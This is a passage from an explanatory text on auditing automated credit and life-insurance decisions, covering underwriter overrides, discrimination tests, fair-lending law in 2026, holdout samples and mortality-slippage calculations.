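An underwriter who catches most planted errors may still believe one group's explanations more readily than another's. A lender therefore has to run separate tests on the software's recommendations, the underwriters' changes to them and the final decisions, because equal treatment at one stage does not guarantee equal treatment at the next.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Examples are an underwriter who accepts a pension letter from a man but rejects the same letter from a woman, and a lender whose software deducts points if the applicant is female. Disparate impact means that a rule or model is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

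Suppose a bank refuses all mortgages below 100,000, and Black applicants tend to buy cheaper homes. The rule never mentions race but turns away Black applicants more often. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) sets out a three-step test for whether such a rule is unlawful in housing. The challenger must first prove the unequal effect. The bank must then prove that the rule is necessary for a legitimate interest, such as covering the fixed cost of processing a loan. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps a flat fee, would serve the same interest. A gap in approval rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law.

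### Equal recommendations, unequal decisions

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, whose underwriters can overrule the software in either direction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends approval | 700 | 700 |
| Refusals that underwriters turn into approvals | +60 | +15 |
| Approvals that underwriters turn into refusals | −20 | −35 |
| Final approvals | 740 | 680 |

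A test of the software alone would show a 70 percent approval rate for both groups. After the overrides, the rates are 74 and 68 percent. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would arise by luck only about 3 times in 1,000. With 100 applicants in each group, it would arise by luck about a third of the time, so a small lender may need several years of decisions before it can conclude anything.

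The override log can help to explain the gap. Suppose the software would have refused 300 people in each group, but the underwriters approved 48 in group A and 12 in group B after each sent a document showing something that the data lacked. If 60 people in each group sent such a document, the underwriters treated similar evidence differently. If 60 people in group A sent one but only 15 in group B did, the underwriters approved four in five in both groups, and the gap comes from who sent documents. The lender should then find out whether its staff asked group A for documents more often, which it can do only if the log records requests as well as decisions.

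If the borrowers whom underwriters rescued from group B default much less often than those rescued from group A, that also suggests the underwriters may have demanded more of group B. But the underwriters rescued only 15 borrowers from group B here. Even if each had a 13.8 percent risk of default, the break-even level in the earlier example, the chance that none of them defaulted would be about 11 percent.

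A gap can also appear when the software and the underwriters each approve both groups at the same rate:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software | 900, of whom 80% approved | 600, of whom 80% approved |
| Referred to underwriters | 100, of whom 40% approved | 400, of whom 40% approved |
| Final approvals | 760 (76%) | 640 (64%) |

Testing the software's decisions and the underwriters' decisions separately would find no gap between the groups. The 12-point gap arises because the software refers group B four times as often, which could happen if many people in that group had short credit histories. Sargeant and colleagues, cited earlier on unequal uncertainty, argue that such a referral rule could itself amount to indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact.

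Underwriters' overrides may also hide a gap between groups in the software's recommendations. If the software recommends approving 70 percent of group A and 64 percent of group B, and overrides bring both to 68 percent, the final approval rates are equal. They will stay equal only as long as underwriters keep making those corrections, and a lender that later automates more refusals will bring the gap back.

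All these tests require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. American mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and sex, but most other consumer lenders generally may not ask about race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. The estimates are often wrong, which makes real gaps look smaller. If the lender in the first table misclassifies a fifth of each group as belonging to the other, it will measure approval rates of 72.8 and 69.2 percent, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 6.

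### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The best experiment on how people handle a discriminatory recommendation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) built a small market for loans and jobs in Italy and Germany.

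They began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. For the hiring half, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending half, each played a trust game. The player received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that paid out 300. The player could then send back any amount from 0 to 300. On average, players sent back 108.

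The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would be in the top 30 percent. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software designed to reduce bias, but it worked poorly when it had to protect both gender and nationality. The "fair" models were fair only in that they left out those two facts. They still used income and education, which can differ between men and women. In the lending half, the generic model classified 91.7 percent of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5 percent. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time.

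In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose among these applicants. Of these professionals, 460 were randomly assigned to work without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of the people they had chosen performed. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, and the researchers explicitly told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. That AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

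The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias. Participants' own stated preferences also affected their choices, about equally strongly in all three groups. This made the researchers less worried that a fair recommendation might give prejudiced people a more accurate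 baseline from which to discriminate.

So the participants did not correct all of the generic AI's bias, and they added their own to the fair AI's recommendations. A lender that removed gender from its model and relied on its staff to correct any remaining bias would still have made biased decisions.

The experiment cannot show how large these effects are in lending. Players in the trust game chose how much to give back, with no contract, credit record or debt collector to consider, whereas many real borrowers default because they have lost a job. The sums were tiny, and participants had to choose between two people, while a bank can approve both or neither. Participants also saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more, so they could not use the soft information that makes human underwriters valuable. Real underwriters, however, rarely get an explicit warning that their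 software discriminates, and might notice its bias even less.

Thirteen of the participants later discussed their choices with the researchers. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted feedback on how their decisions turned out and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A lender could, for example, show each underwriter a yearly version of the first table above, if the numbers are large enough.

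The findings are also relevant to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, interpret these rights as including protection from discrimination, and criticise the Act for including too little about oversight by the organisation as a whole. The experiment supports that criticism, because a participant judging 12 pairs could hardly have noticed a pattern that the researchers found by comparing thousands of choices.

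### Mortgage decisions after an automated recommendation

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) used data on real American mortgage applications that recorded both the automated underwriting system's recommendation and the lender's final decision. Systems such as Desktop Underwriter do not use an applicant's race. If lenders refuse minority applicants more often than white applicants with the same recommendation and similar finances, the difference must come from something the lender knew or did that the data leave out.

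Minority applicants had lower credit scores and were less likely to get an automated approval. Differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in refusals. After the three economists accounted for those differences, a gap of about 1 to 2 percentage points remained. They used the automated recommendations to show that their data lacked some relevant risk factors, and concluded that these factors explained at least part of the remaining gap. In their view, unequal treatment by lenders had recently played a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

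This is consistent with the claim by fair-lending groups, which Rouzer (2026) repeats in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, that lenders refuse applicants of color more often even after allowing for credit score, income and loan size. The gap that remains after such adjustments can still be much smaller than the raw one. But the result of Bhutta and colleagues is mainly about disparate treatment. A system that ignores race can still refuse minority applicants more often because it relies on credit scores, and a study that adjusts for those scores hides that part of the gap. A study of applications also cannot count the people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying.

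The mortgage study found a smaller gap than the European experiment might suggest. One likely reason is that mortgage underwriters have less freedom, because rules like Fannie Mae's discourage lenders from overruling the software. An online lender whose underwriters can approve whomever they like should not assume its own gap is as small.

### Apple Card and Earnest

Two state investigations show what regulators look for. The first began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and decided who got it. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report in March 2021.

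The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and looked for disparate treatment and disparate impact. It found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and Goldman Sachs could give reasons for the decisions people had complained about. Spouses who share their money may have very different credit records, for instance if one holds the cards and the other is only an authorised user. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

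A striking pair of cases can thus be consistent with equal treatment of the two groups, and a lender can have a large gap between the groups without any single refusal looking odd. The inquiry also left a broader question open. If women are more often the spouse with the thinner record, a model can treat equal records equally and still give women lower limits on average. The lender would then have to justify using those records.

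The second case involved Earnest, a company that refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. The allegations, which no court ruled on, covered every stage at which discrimination can enter a lending decision.

One of Earnest's models used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their student loans. Two graduates with the same income and debts could get different scores because they had attended different colleges. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Until 2023, Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the permit for permanent residence. If a rule like this removes people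 before the model scores them, a test that compares the scores of different groups will miss its effect.

The attorney general also objected to underwriters' discretion, alleging that Earnest did not control it properly and had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. Such training can pass human bias on to software. Suppose underwriters used to refuse graduates of certain colleges on a hunch, and a model is trained to predict their decisions. The model will give new applicants from those colleges low scores, which an underwriter may mistake for independent confirmation of the hunch. Training on whether borrowers repaid avoids this problem, but the data still leave out everyone the underwriters refused.

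The settlement required Earnest to test its models and adopt written policies and controls. It also covered adverse action notices, which must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision.

### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado has gone further than most American states in requiring insurers to look for discrimination. A 2021 law bars them from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Outside data can include credit records, shopping habits and social media activity, which have no obvious connection with someone's health or driving.

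A Colorado regulation that took effect in November 2023 applied the law to life insurers. They must keep an inventory of the outside data and models they use, make senior managers responsible for them, document how they test for unfair discrimination and report to the state every year. In 2025 the state extended the regulation to private car insurance and health insurance.

That regulation lets insurers choose their own statistical tests. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft that would have prescribed a test for life insurance. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address, then compare approval rates after adjusting for a short list of factors such as age and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically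 significant, the insurer would have to investigate which data caused the difference. A similar test would have applied to premiums, with a threshold of 5 percent.

The gap between the invented lender's final approval rates, 74 and 68 percent, would exceed that threshold if the adjustments left it unchanged, whereas its software's recommendations would pass easily. This is a good reason to apply such a test to final decisions. The weakness of a fixed threshold is that an insurer with a million applicants and a gap of 4.9 points would have no duty to look further, although that gap could mean thousands of people refused.

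Adjusting for more factors can make a gap disappear. If an insurer adjusts for credit score, and the score itself disadvantages one group, the test will show little difference. Colorado's short list of factors limits this problem, but some of the measured gap may then reflect real differences in health. Insurers can report results with and without the extra adjustments, which at least shows how much the gap depends on that choice.

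### Federal law on lending at the end of 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in every kind of credit. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, but not to credit cards or car loans. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, reversed this in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The change took effect on July 21, 2026.

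The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and it gave central importance to the Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Those words refer to a result, whatever the motive. ECOA forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and has no comparable phrase. The CFPB adds that the older regulation rested entirely on reports by congressional committees, which are not law.

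Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact, in the 1971 employment case *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed ECOA. They also note that a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Their best point may be that, in another part of *Inclusive Communities*, the Court held that disparate impact is also covered by the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which forbids discrimination in much the same words as ECOA. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that ECOA contains nothing similar.

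Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows such claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, without analysing the statute's wording, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on ECOA. Since its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency, so the CFPB's reading may not last.

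The two sides also disagree about incentives. The CFPB fears that lenders will adjust their policies by race to avoid lawsuits, and will avoid new models that might widen access to credit, because they cannot predict the effect on each group. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the American Bankers Association, that the housing rule "creates incentives to discriminate rather than reducing discrimination". Opponents answered that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that a loan to one applicant does not take a loan away from another. They also argued that disparate impact matters most for AI models, where intent is hardest to prove.

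The fear is reasonable if a lender responds to a gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which would be disparate treatment. It is weaker if the lender drops a variable, such as a college's default rate, that causes most of the gap and adds almost nothing to predictive accuracy, because dropping it changes the rule for everyone. Neither side had figures showing how often lenders do either, and the CFPB told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it lacked data to quantify how much the new rule would reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure.

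Federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact in credit. The CFPB closed every examination and investigation that relied on it (Legal 500, *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025*, 2026). Two bank regulators have removed it from their examinations, and in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would not bring disparate impact claims either (Legal 500, *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends*, 2026).

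Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. Fair-housing groups filed one in Washington in May 2026, along with two companies that sell discrimination testing and therefore have a commercial interest in the outcome. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. The last written argument is due by January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in October. In November, the CFPB argued in the Washington case that the challenge is largely a disagreement about policy, according to Perera (2026), in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*.

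For mortgages, disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule and leaving the details to the courts. Removing the rule would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, which allows these claims but requires a challenger to show a robust causal link between a lender's policy and the gap.

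States are moving the other way. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

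Even some businesses that supported the CFPB's change wanted to keep testing, because other laws still apply to them. They asked the agency to confirm that they could continue estimating applicants' race and sex to check their own decisions. The CFPB did not prohibit the practice, but it declined to write this confirmation into the regulation, saying that such guidance would be too detailed and that it has no authority over the other laws.

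The change in federal policy affects tests of models more than tests of underwriters. If the CFPB is right, a lender that uses a college's default rate for honest business reasons no longer risks an ECOA claim over the rate's unequal effects. But if its underwriters accept pension letters from group A but reject the same letters from group B because of race or sex, that is disparate treatment, which ECOA prohibits whether or not the CFPB is right. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court may eventually apply a different reading of the law to a refusal made today. A lender that stops keeping the data now could find it hard to defend that refusal.

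## Auditing the decisions that no underwriter saw

Comparing approval rates between groups can reveal discrimination, but it does not show whether the software was right about the applicants it decided alone. A company gets a second opinion when an underwriter reads a file, but for a straight-through decision it has to arrange one. Life insurers have a strong reason to do so, because most people who buy a policy at 40 will die decades later, and by the time their claims show whether the decisions were right, the insurer will have long since replaced the software.

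### Life insurance without a blood test

Traditional life insurance underwriting involves a physical examination and blood and urine tests. Accelerated underwriting can shorten the process from several weeks to a few hours, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, an overview by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

Maria, an invented applicant, is 42 and wants $500,000 of cover for 20 years. The insurer first checks that she is eligible for the quick route. Klein and Li's *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (2023) found that the most common limits among 24 American insurers were ages 18 to 60 and cover of $100,000 to $1 million. Maria would qualify under those limits.

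The insurer then collects data. Nearly all the insurers in the survey used the application form, the applicant's prescription history and driving record, and a file from MIB, an exchange through which insurers share information from earlier applications. Most also interviewed applicants, and 11 used credit data when deciding whether to waive the tests.

Fixed rules screen out applicants who plainly need tests, such as those who declare diabetes. Models assess the rest, and the software puts each person in a risk class with its own premium. If Maria's data are incomplete or worrying, she goes to full underwriting or to an underwriter. At 13 of the 24 insurers, the underwriter could use medical records to settle some of these cases without blood tests. If her data are complete and raise no concerns, the insurer may sell her a policy at the price for the best risk class, although nobody has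 examined her or read her file.

On average, 59 percent of applications were eligible for the quick route in 2022, and the insurers expected to waive the tests for 46 percent of those.

### Holdouts and audits after issue

Insurers can check a decision like Maria's before or after her policy begins. To check before, the insurer randomly picks some applicants who are eligible for the quick route and sends them through full underwriting. These applicants are called random holdouts. If Maria is one, someone weighs her and takes blood, an underwriter decides which class she belongs in, and the insurer compares that class with the software's. In an audit after issue, the insurer orders her doctor's notes or electronic health records, and an underwriter uses them to work out which class she should have had.

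The two checks find different errors. Holdouts are better at exposing smokers who said they did not smoke, because insurers' laboratories routinely test for cotinine, a trace of nicotine. *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a paper from Munich Re, which insures other insurers, reports that holdouts also find cholesterol problems twice as often as audits do. The medical records used in audits more often reveal undisclosed illnesses and drug or alcohol problems, the usual reasons for finding that the insurer should have refused or postponed the application. But an audit cannot find a disease that no doctor has diagnosed, and records may be easier to obtain for people who see doctors often.

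Holdouts also reveal applicants whom the software would have overcharged, and they do so nine times as often as audits. Auditors mostly look for reasons to give an applicant a worse risk rating. An insurer should count overcharges separately from undercharges, because the two cancel out in an average, and a small average error can hide many large ones.

Unlike a holdout, which happens before the insurer has promised anything, an audit may end with Maria losing a policy she was relying on. All 24 insurers in Klein and Li's survey would cancel a policy over a material misstatement. Of the 15 that conducted audits, five would cancel every policy they should have refused, and ten would cancel only some. If Maria had answered truthfully and the insurer's rules were too loose, the insurer would have no misstatement to act on and would probably have to keep covering her.

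Both checks need evidence that the software did not have. Munich Re tested more than 800 files and found that adding electronic health records at the application stage raised the share of cases that insurers could decide without traditional tests from 68 to 79 percent. An insurer that uses the records at that stage will learn little from auditing with them, because the software has already taken them into account.

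Many insurers also audit suspicious cases, for example all the policies sold by an agent with a poor record. This catches more errors per file, but the error rate among that agent's customers can't be used to estimate the rate among other customers.

### Where in the process to draw the holdouts

Munich Re's *Random holdouts* advises insurers to choose holdouts after the software has applied all its rules, and only from applicants it would have accepted. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible and 57 of them are uninsurable. The software sends 400 people to full underwriting, including 45 of the 57. It would accept the other 600, of whom 12, or 2 percent, are uninsurable. An insurer that drew its holdouts from all 1,000 would find that 5.7 percent were uninsurable, nearly three times the share among those the software would accept.

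An early draw is useful for a different purpose, testing whether each rule removes the right people. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* suggests a way to get both results. The insurer randomly marks applicants at the start, runs the software on them as usual, records its decision and then tests them anyway. The test results show how many bad risks the software would have accepted and whether it was justified in removing the others. If the insurer's systems can't do this, Munich Re recommends drawing the holdouts last.

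The insurer must also store the class that the software assigns to each holdout. Some insurers' systems send holdouts straight to testing without assigning a class, so there is nothing to compare with the underwriter's decision.

Munich Re suggests several hundred to a thousand holdouts a year. In Klein and Li's survey, insurers held out an average of 4 percent of eligible applications in 2022, down from 8 percent in 2019. Holdouts annoy applicants who expected a quick answer, and some buy elsewhere. Insurers therefore often test a large share at first, then fewer, and concentrate on older applicants and larger policies. This is sensible as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. If an insurer tests one in ten 55-year-olds and one in fifty 30-year-olds, each 30-year-old tested must count five times as much in the average as each 55-year-old.

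### Calculating mortality slippage

Mortality slippage is the extra expected deaths an insurer takes on because quick underwriting put some people in too good a risk class. Suppose the software gave the best class to 100 holdouts, and full underwriting found the following:

| Result of full underwriting | Holdouts | Mortality relative to the best class | Contribution to slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
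| Belongs in the best class | 90 | 100% | 0 points |
| Belongs in a worse class | 8 | 140% | 3.2 points |
| Should have been refused | 2 | 400% | 6.0 points |

The group's average mortality, with the best class as 1, is

$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.4 + 2 \times 4}{100} = 1.092.$$

Slippage is therefore 9.2 percent, and two people account for about two thirds of it. PartnerRe (2024), another reinsurer, found the same pattern in real audit results from across the industry, where rare but severe cases that the insurer should have refused contributed more to slippage than any other kind of error.

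The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two such cases. If 2 of 100 holdouts should have been refused, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Slippage could be from about 4 to 24 percent, even if the other figures in the table are exactly right. If the true share is 2 percent, a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing no such case, and the insurer would then report slippage of 3.2 percent. The sample has a 5 percent chance of containing at least five, and the insurer would then report 18.2 percent or more. With 1,000 holdouts and 20 missed refusals, the interval for slippage narrows to about 7 to 12 percent.

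PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* shows how the problem can affect profits. PartnerRe simulated groups of 1,000 men aged 50 with ten-year policies averaging $1 million. With data sources typical of current programmes, the median group contained nine men whose laboratory results alone would have justified refusal, but a tenth of the groups had five or fewer and a tenth had 13 or more. A target profit margin of 5 percent shrank to 4 percent in the groups with fewer such men and to 1 percent in those with more. An insurer that set its prices from one such sample could easily get them wrong.

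Even with an accurate count of missed refusals, their cost is uncertain, because insurers never insured the applicants they refused and so have little evidence on how long those people live. PartnerRe's *Hidden Volatility* estimates that 45-year-olds who would have been refused have between 432 and 837 percent of the mortality in a standard industry table over the term of a policy, depending on their sex and the length of the term. If these figures replaced the 400 percent in the example, slippage would be between 9.8 and 17.9 percent.

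The multiples are highest for short policies because many of these people are at greatest risk soon after they apply. PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026) compared laboratory results with later deaths and found that applicants with severely abnormal readings of a liver enzyme had very high mortality in the first years and lower mortality after that. For applicants with a body mass index above 50, the extra risk stayed fairly constant.

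Applicants who drop out can bias the estimate even in a large sample. In an earlier Munich Re survey, about 10 percent of holdouts withdrew. Suppose the insurer in the example had chosen 111 people, and 11 withdrew when they heard about the blood test. If two of the 11 were uninsurable and the other nine belonged in the best class, true slippage would be 13.7 percent rather than 9.2. An applicant who lied about smoking has an obvious reason to withdraw, so insurers should watch the withdrawal rate as closely as the test results.

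### Munich Re's study of 30 programmes

Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, analysed 11 years of holdouts and audits that American insurers had supplied to Munich Re, covering more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes. The checks agreed with the software's risk class in 81 percent of cases, with 77 percent agreement in holdouts and 86 percent in audits. The errors found in audits were more serious, however, and estimated slippage was 12 percent from holdouts and 15 percent from audits.

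Slippage rose over the years, partly because new programmes joined the study. But among programmes with data for consecutive years, more had rising slippage than falling. Seeman and Herzog suggest that more people now know they can get a policy without a blood test, which may attract applicants with something to hide. About 40 percent of the tobacco users whom the checks identified had not disclosed their tobacco use.

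Slippage was higher for older applicants but lower for larger policies, possibly because insurers demand more data and use underwriters more often when more money is at stake. Buyers of large policies may also differ in other ways, so the lower slippage is only weak evidence that human review helped.

Klein and Li's survey found more slippage from holdouts than from audits, averaging 15 percent and 9 percent respectively, whereas Munich Re found more from audits. Only six to nine insurers in the survey supplied audit results in any year, and not all of them also supplied holdout results. Munich Re's finding also held within the four programmes that used both checks, which is a fairer comparison but a small sample. Individual insurers' results varied far more than the averages. In 2022 the survey's holdout estimates ranged from a 4 percent improvement to 70 percent slippage.

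All these figures are based on the difference between two risk classes and the assumption that mortality will differ accordingly, not on counts of deaths. PartnerRe wrote in 2026 that credible direct measurements were still many years away. Munich Re, PartnerRe and RGA, whose work on assumptions follows, also have a commercial interest in the subject. As reinsurers, they lose money if slippage is worse than they expected, so they have reason to measure it well. But they also negotiate prices with the insurers they study and offer them advice or monitoring tools, so they gain if insurers take the problem seriously.

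### How assumptions change the estimate

In RGA's *The Danger of Keeping it Too Simple with Digital Underwriting Evidence*, Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025) used electronic health records to reassess 156 applications that two insurers had accepted through accelerated underwriting. Expected mortality was 38 percent higher than originally estimated. Measured as a reduction from the higher figure, the saving from using the records is 1 − 1/1.38, or about 27 percent.

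Even that figure depends heavily on 13 people whom the underwriters would have refused after seeing the records. The researchers assumed that these 13 would die at the same rate as applicants whom insurers had refused in the past, which is hard to verify. Without them, a twelfth of the sample, the saving was 14 percent, about half the original estimate.

Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, explain why failing to refuse an applicant needs different treatment from putting one in the wrong risk class. If Maria belongs in the second-best class but gets the best, the insurer charges her too little, but it would have covered her either way. If it should have refused her, it has added a person, and perhaps a death, that it would otherwise have avoided. In the example above, 3.2 points of slippage come from missing premium and 6 from extra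 deaths. The insurer can recover the missing premium by tightening its criteria for the best class, but it can avoid the extra deaths only by identifying the applicants it should refuse.

The estimate also depends on what is assumed about applicants whom the new method refuses but full underwriting would accept. Suppose both methods accept 930 of 1,000 applicants and both refuse 20. The new method accepts another 20 whom full underwriting would refuse, and refuses 30 whom full underwriting would accept. As before, applicants whom full underwriting would refuse have four times normal mortality. If the 30 are ordinary healthy people refused by mistake, slippage is 6.3 percent. If they were refused because of real dangers that full underwriting missed, and also have four times normal mortality, the new method improves mortality by 3.2 percent. The insurer's records do not show which is true.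 Hu and Pickett recommend making such assumptions explicit, and RGA has published its estimates as a range between the results of these two assumptions.

Holdouts drawn only from accepted applicants leave out these 30 people, so they measure how many bad risks the software accepts but not how many good ones it refuses. To find that out, an insurer must also send a random sample of automatic refusals to full underwriting.

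The insurer still has to decide how much slippage to accept. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026) argue that slippage is better measured as a percentage if the quick route brings in more customers, because their premiums help pay for the extra deaths. If the quick route only saves the cost of tests, the insurer should compare amounts of money. In their example, putting a 35-year-old non-smoker with $250,000 of cover for 20 years in the best class instead of the standard one adds $69 to the present value of expected claims. If one such applicant in ten got the wrong class, the cost would be $6.90 per policy, which could well be less than the cost of testing everyone. For older people with larger policies, the same percentage error can cost far more.

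### Checking a lender's automatic decisions

Lenders can copy only part of this method. Full underwriting gives a life insurer a reasonable estimate of an applicant's true risk within weeks, because blood tests reveal new facts and the risk classes are based on decades of mortality data. Lenders have no comparable test. An underwriter who rereads a loan application can find errors in it, but the lender has to make the loan and wait to find out whether the borrower repays.

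Rereading is still worthwhile. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automatic decisions a month and sends a random 200 to underwriters. At 40 per review, as in the earlier examples, this costs 8,000 a month. The underwriters should see the original documents but not the software's decision, and should be able to phone the applicant. If they find a serious error in six files, or 3 percent, the true rate is probably between 1 and 6 percent, assuming they catch every error. If a test with planted errors has shown that they catch only half, the best estimate doubles to 6 percent.

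The lender should sample refusals and approvals separately so that it has enough of both. An underwriter who reads a refusal before the lender sends it can still reverse it. The German with the severance payment might have been approved if his refusal had been sampled, but only if the underwriter had asked how he planned to live until his pension started.

The lender should also watch whether its applicants are changing, which it can do without waiting for defaults. Suppose that when it built its model, 50 percent of applicants were low risk, 30 percent medium and 20 percent high, and that the shares are now 40, 30 and 30 percent. Lenders often summarise such a change with the population stability index,

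$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (n_i - o_i)\ln\frac{n_i}{o_i},$$

where *o* is the old share of each group and *n* the new one. Here it is 0.06, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. Yet the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half. A manager should therefore look at the shares themselves, and find out whether a new advertising campaign, a broker or a competitor's stricter policy has caused the change.

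Defaults can also rise when applicants look the same as before. If 1,000 borrowers each had an estimated risk of 4 percent, about 40 should default. If 60 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model is probably no longer well calibrated. Final results take years, so the lender can compare early missed payments with those of previous borrowers when their loans were the same age. Banks do this as part of model risk management, their procedures for validating, monitoring and governing their models. The comparison works only for people who received loans, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

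### Lending to refused applicants by lottery

A lender can fill that gap the same way it can test its underwriters' refusals, by approving a small random sample, this time of applicants who scored just below the cut-off. The hypothetical lender from earlier sections gains 800 from a good loan, loses 5,000 from a default and automatically refuses anyone whose risk is above 16.9 percent. Suppose that each year it refuses 5,000 people with estimated risks of around 20 percent, and that it now lends to 200 of them, chosen at random.

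If the model is right, about 40 borrowers will default and the experiment will lose 72,000. If only 24 default, the lender will make 20,800 and learn that the model overestimates the risk, because the plausible range for the true default rate is then about 8 to 17 percent. But that range includes the break-even rate of 13.8 percent, so the lender still won't know whether lending to the whole group would be profitable. The lender would need about 1,250 loans to distinguish a true rate of 12 percent from 13.8 with reasonable confidence, and those loans would lose 450,000 if the model is right. If the true rate is 12 percent, lending to all 5,000 would earn 520,000 a year.

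A lender with little reason to doubt its model should therefore start with a small sample, spread it over several years and stop if early results are bad. It can also sample more people close to the cut-off, where the expected loss per loan is smaller (186 at a risk of 17 percent, against 534 at 23 percent). As with holdouts of different ages, it must then give more weight to the groups it sampled less. Smaller loans would also reduce losses, but they are easier to repay, so the results might not apply to loans of the normal size. Charging a higher rate could distort the results in the opposite direction.

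The lottery also raises a question of fairness that holdouts in insurance do not. An applicant in a holdout faces a blood test and a delay, whereas a borrower who defaults may face debt collectors and years of poor credit. The lender makes these loans even though it estimates that the borrowers are too likely to default. Its own losses do not excuse the harm, because it chose to run the experiment and the borrower probably did not know about it.

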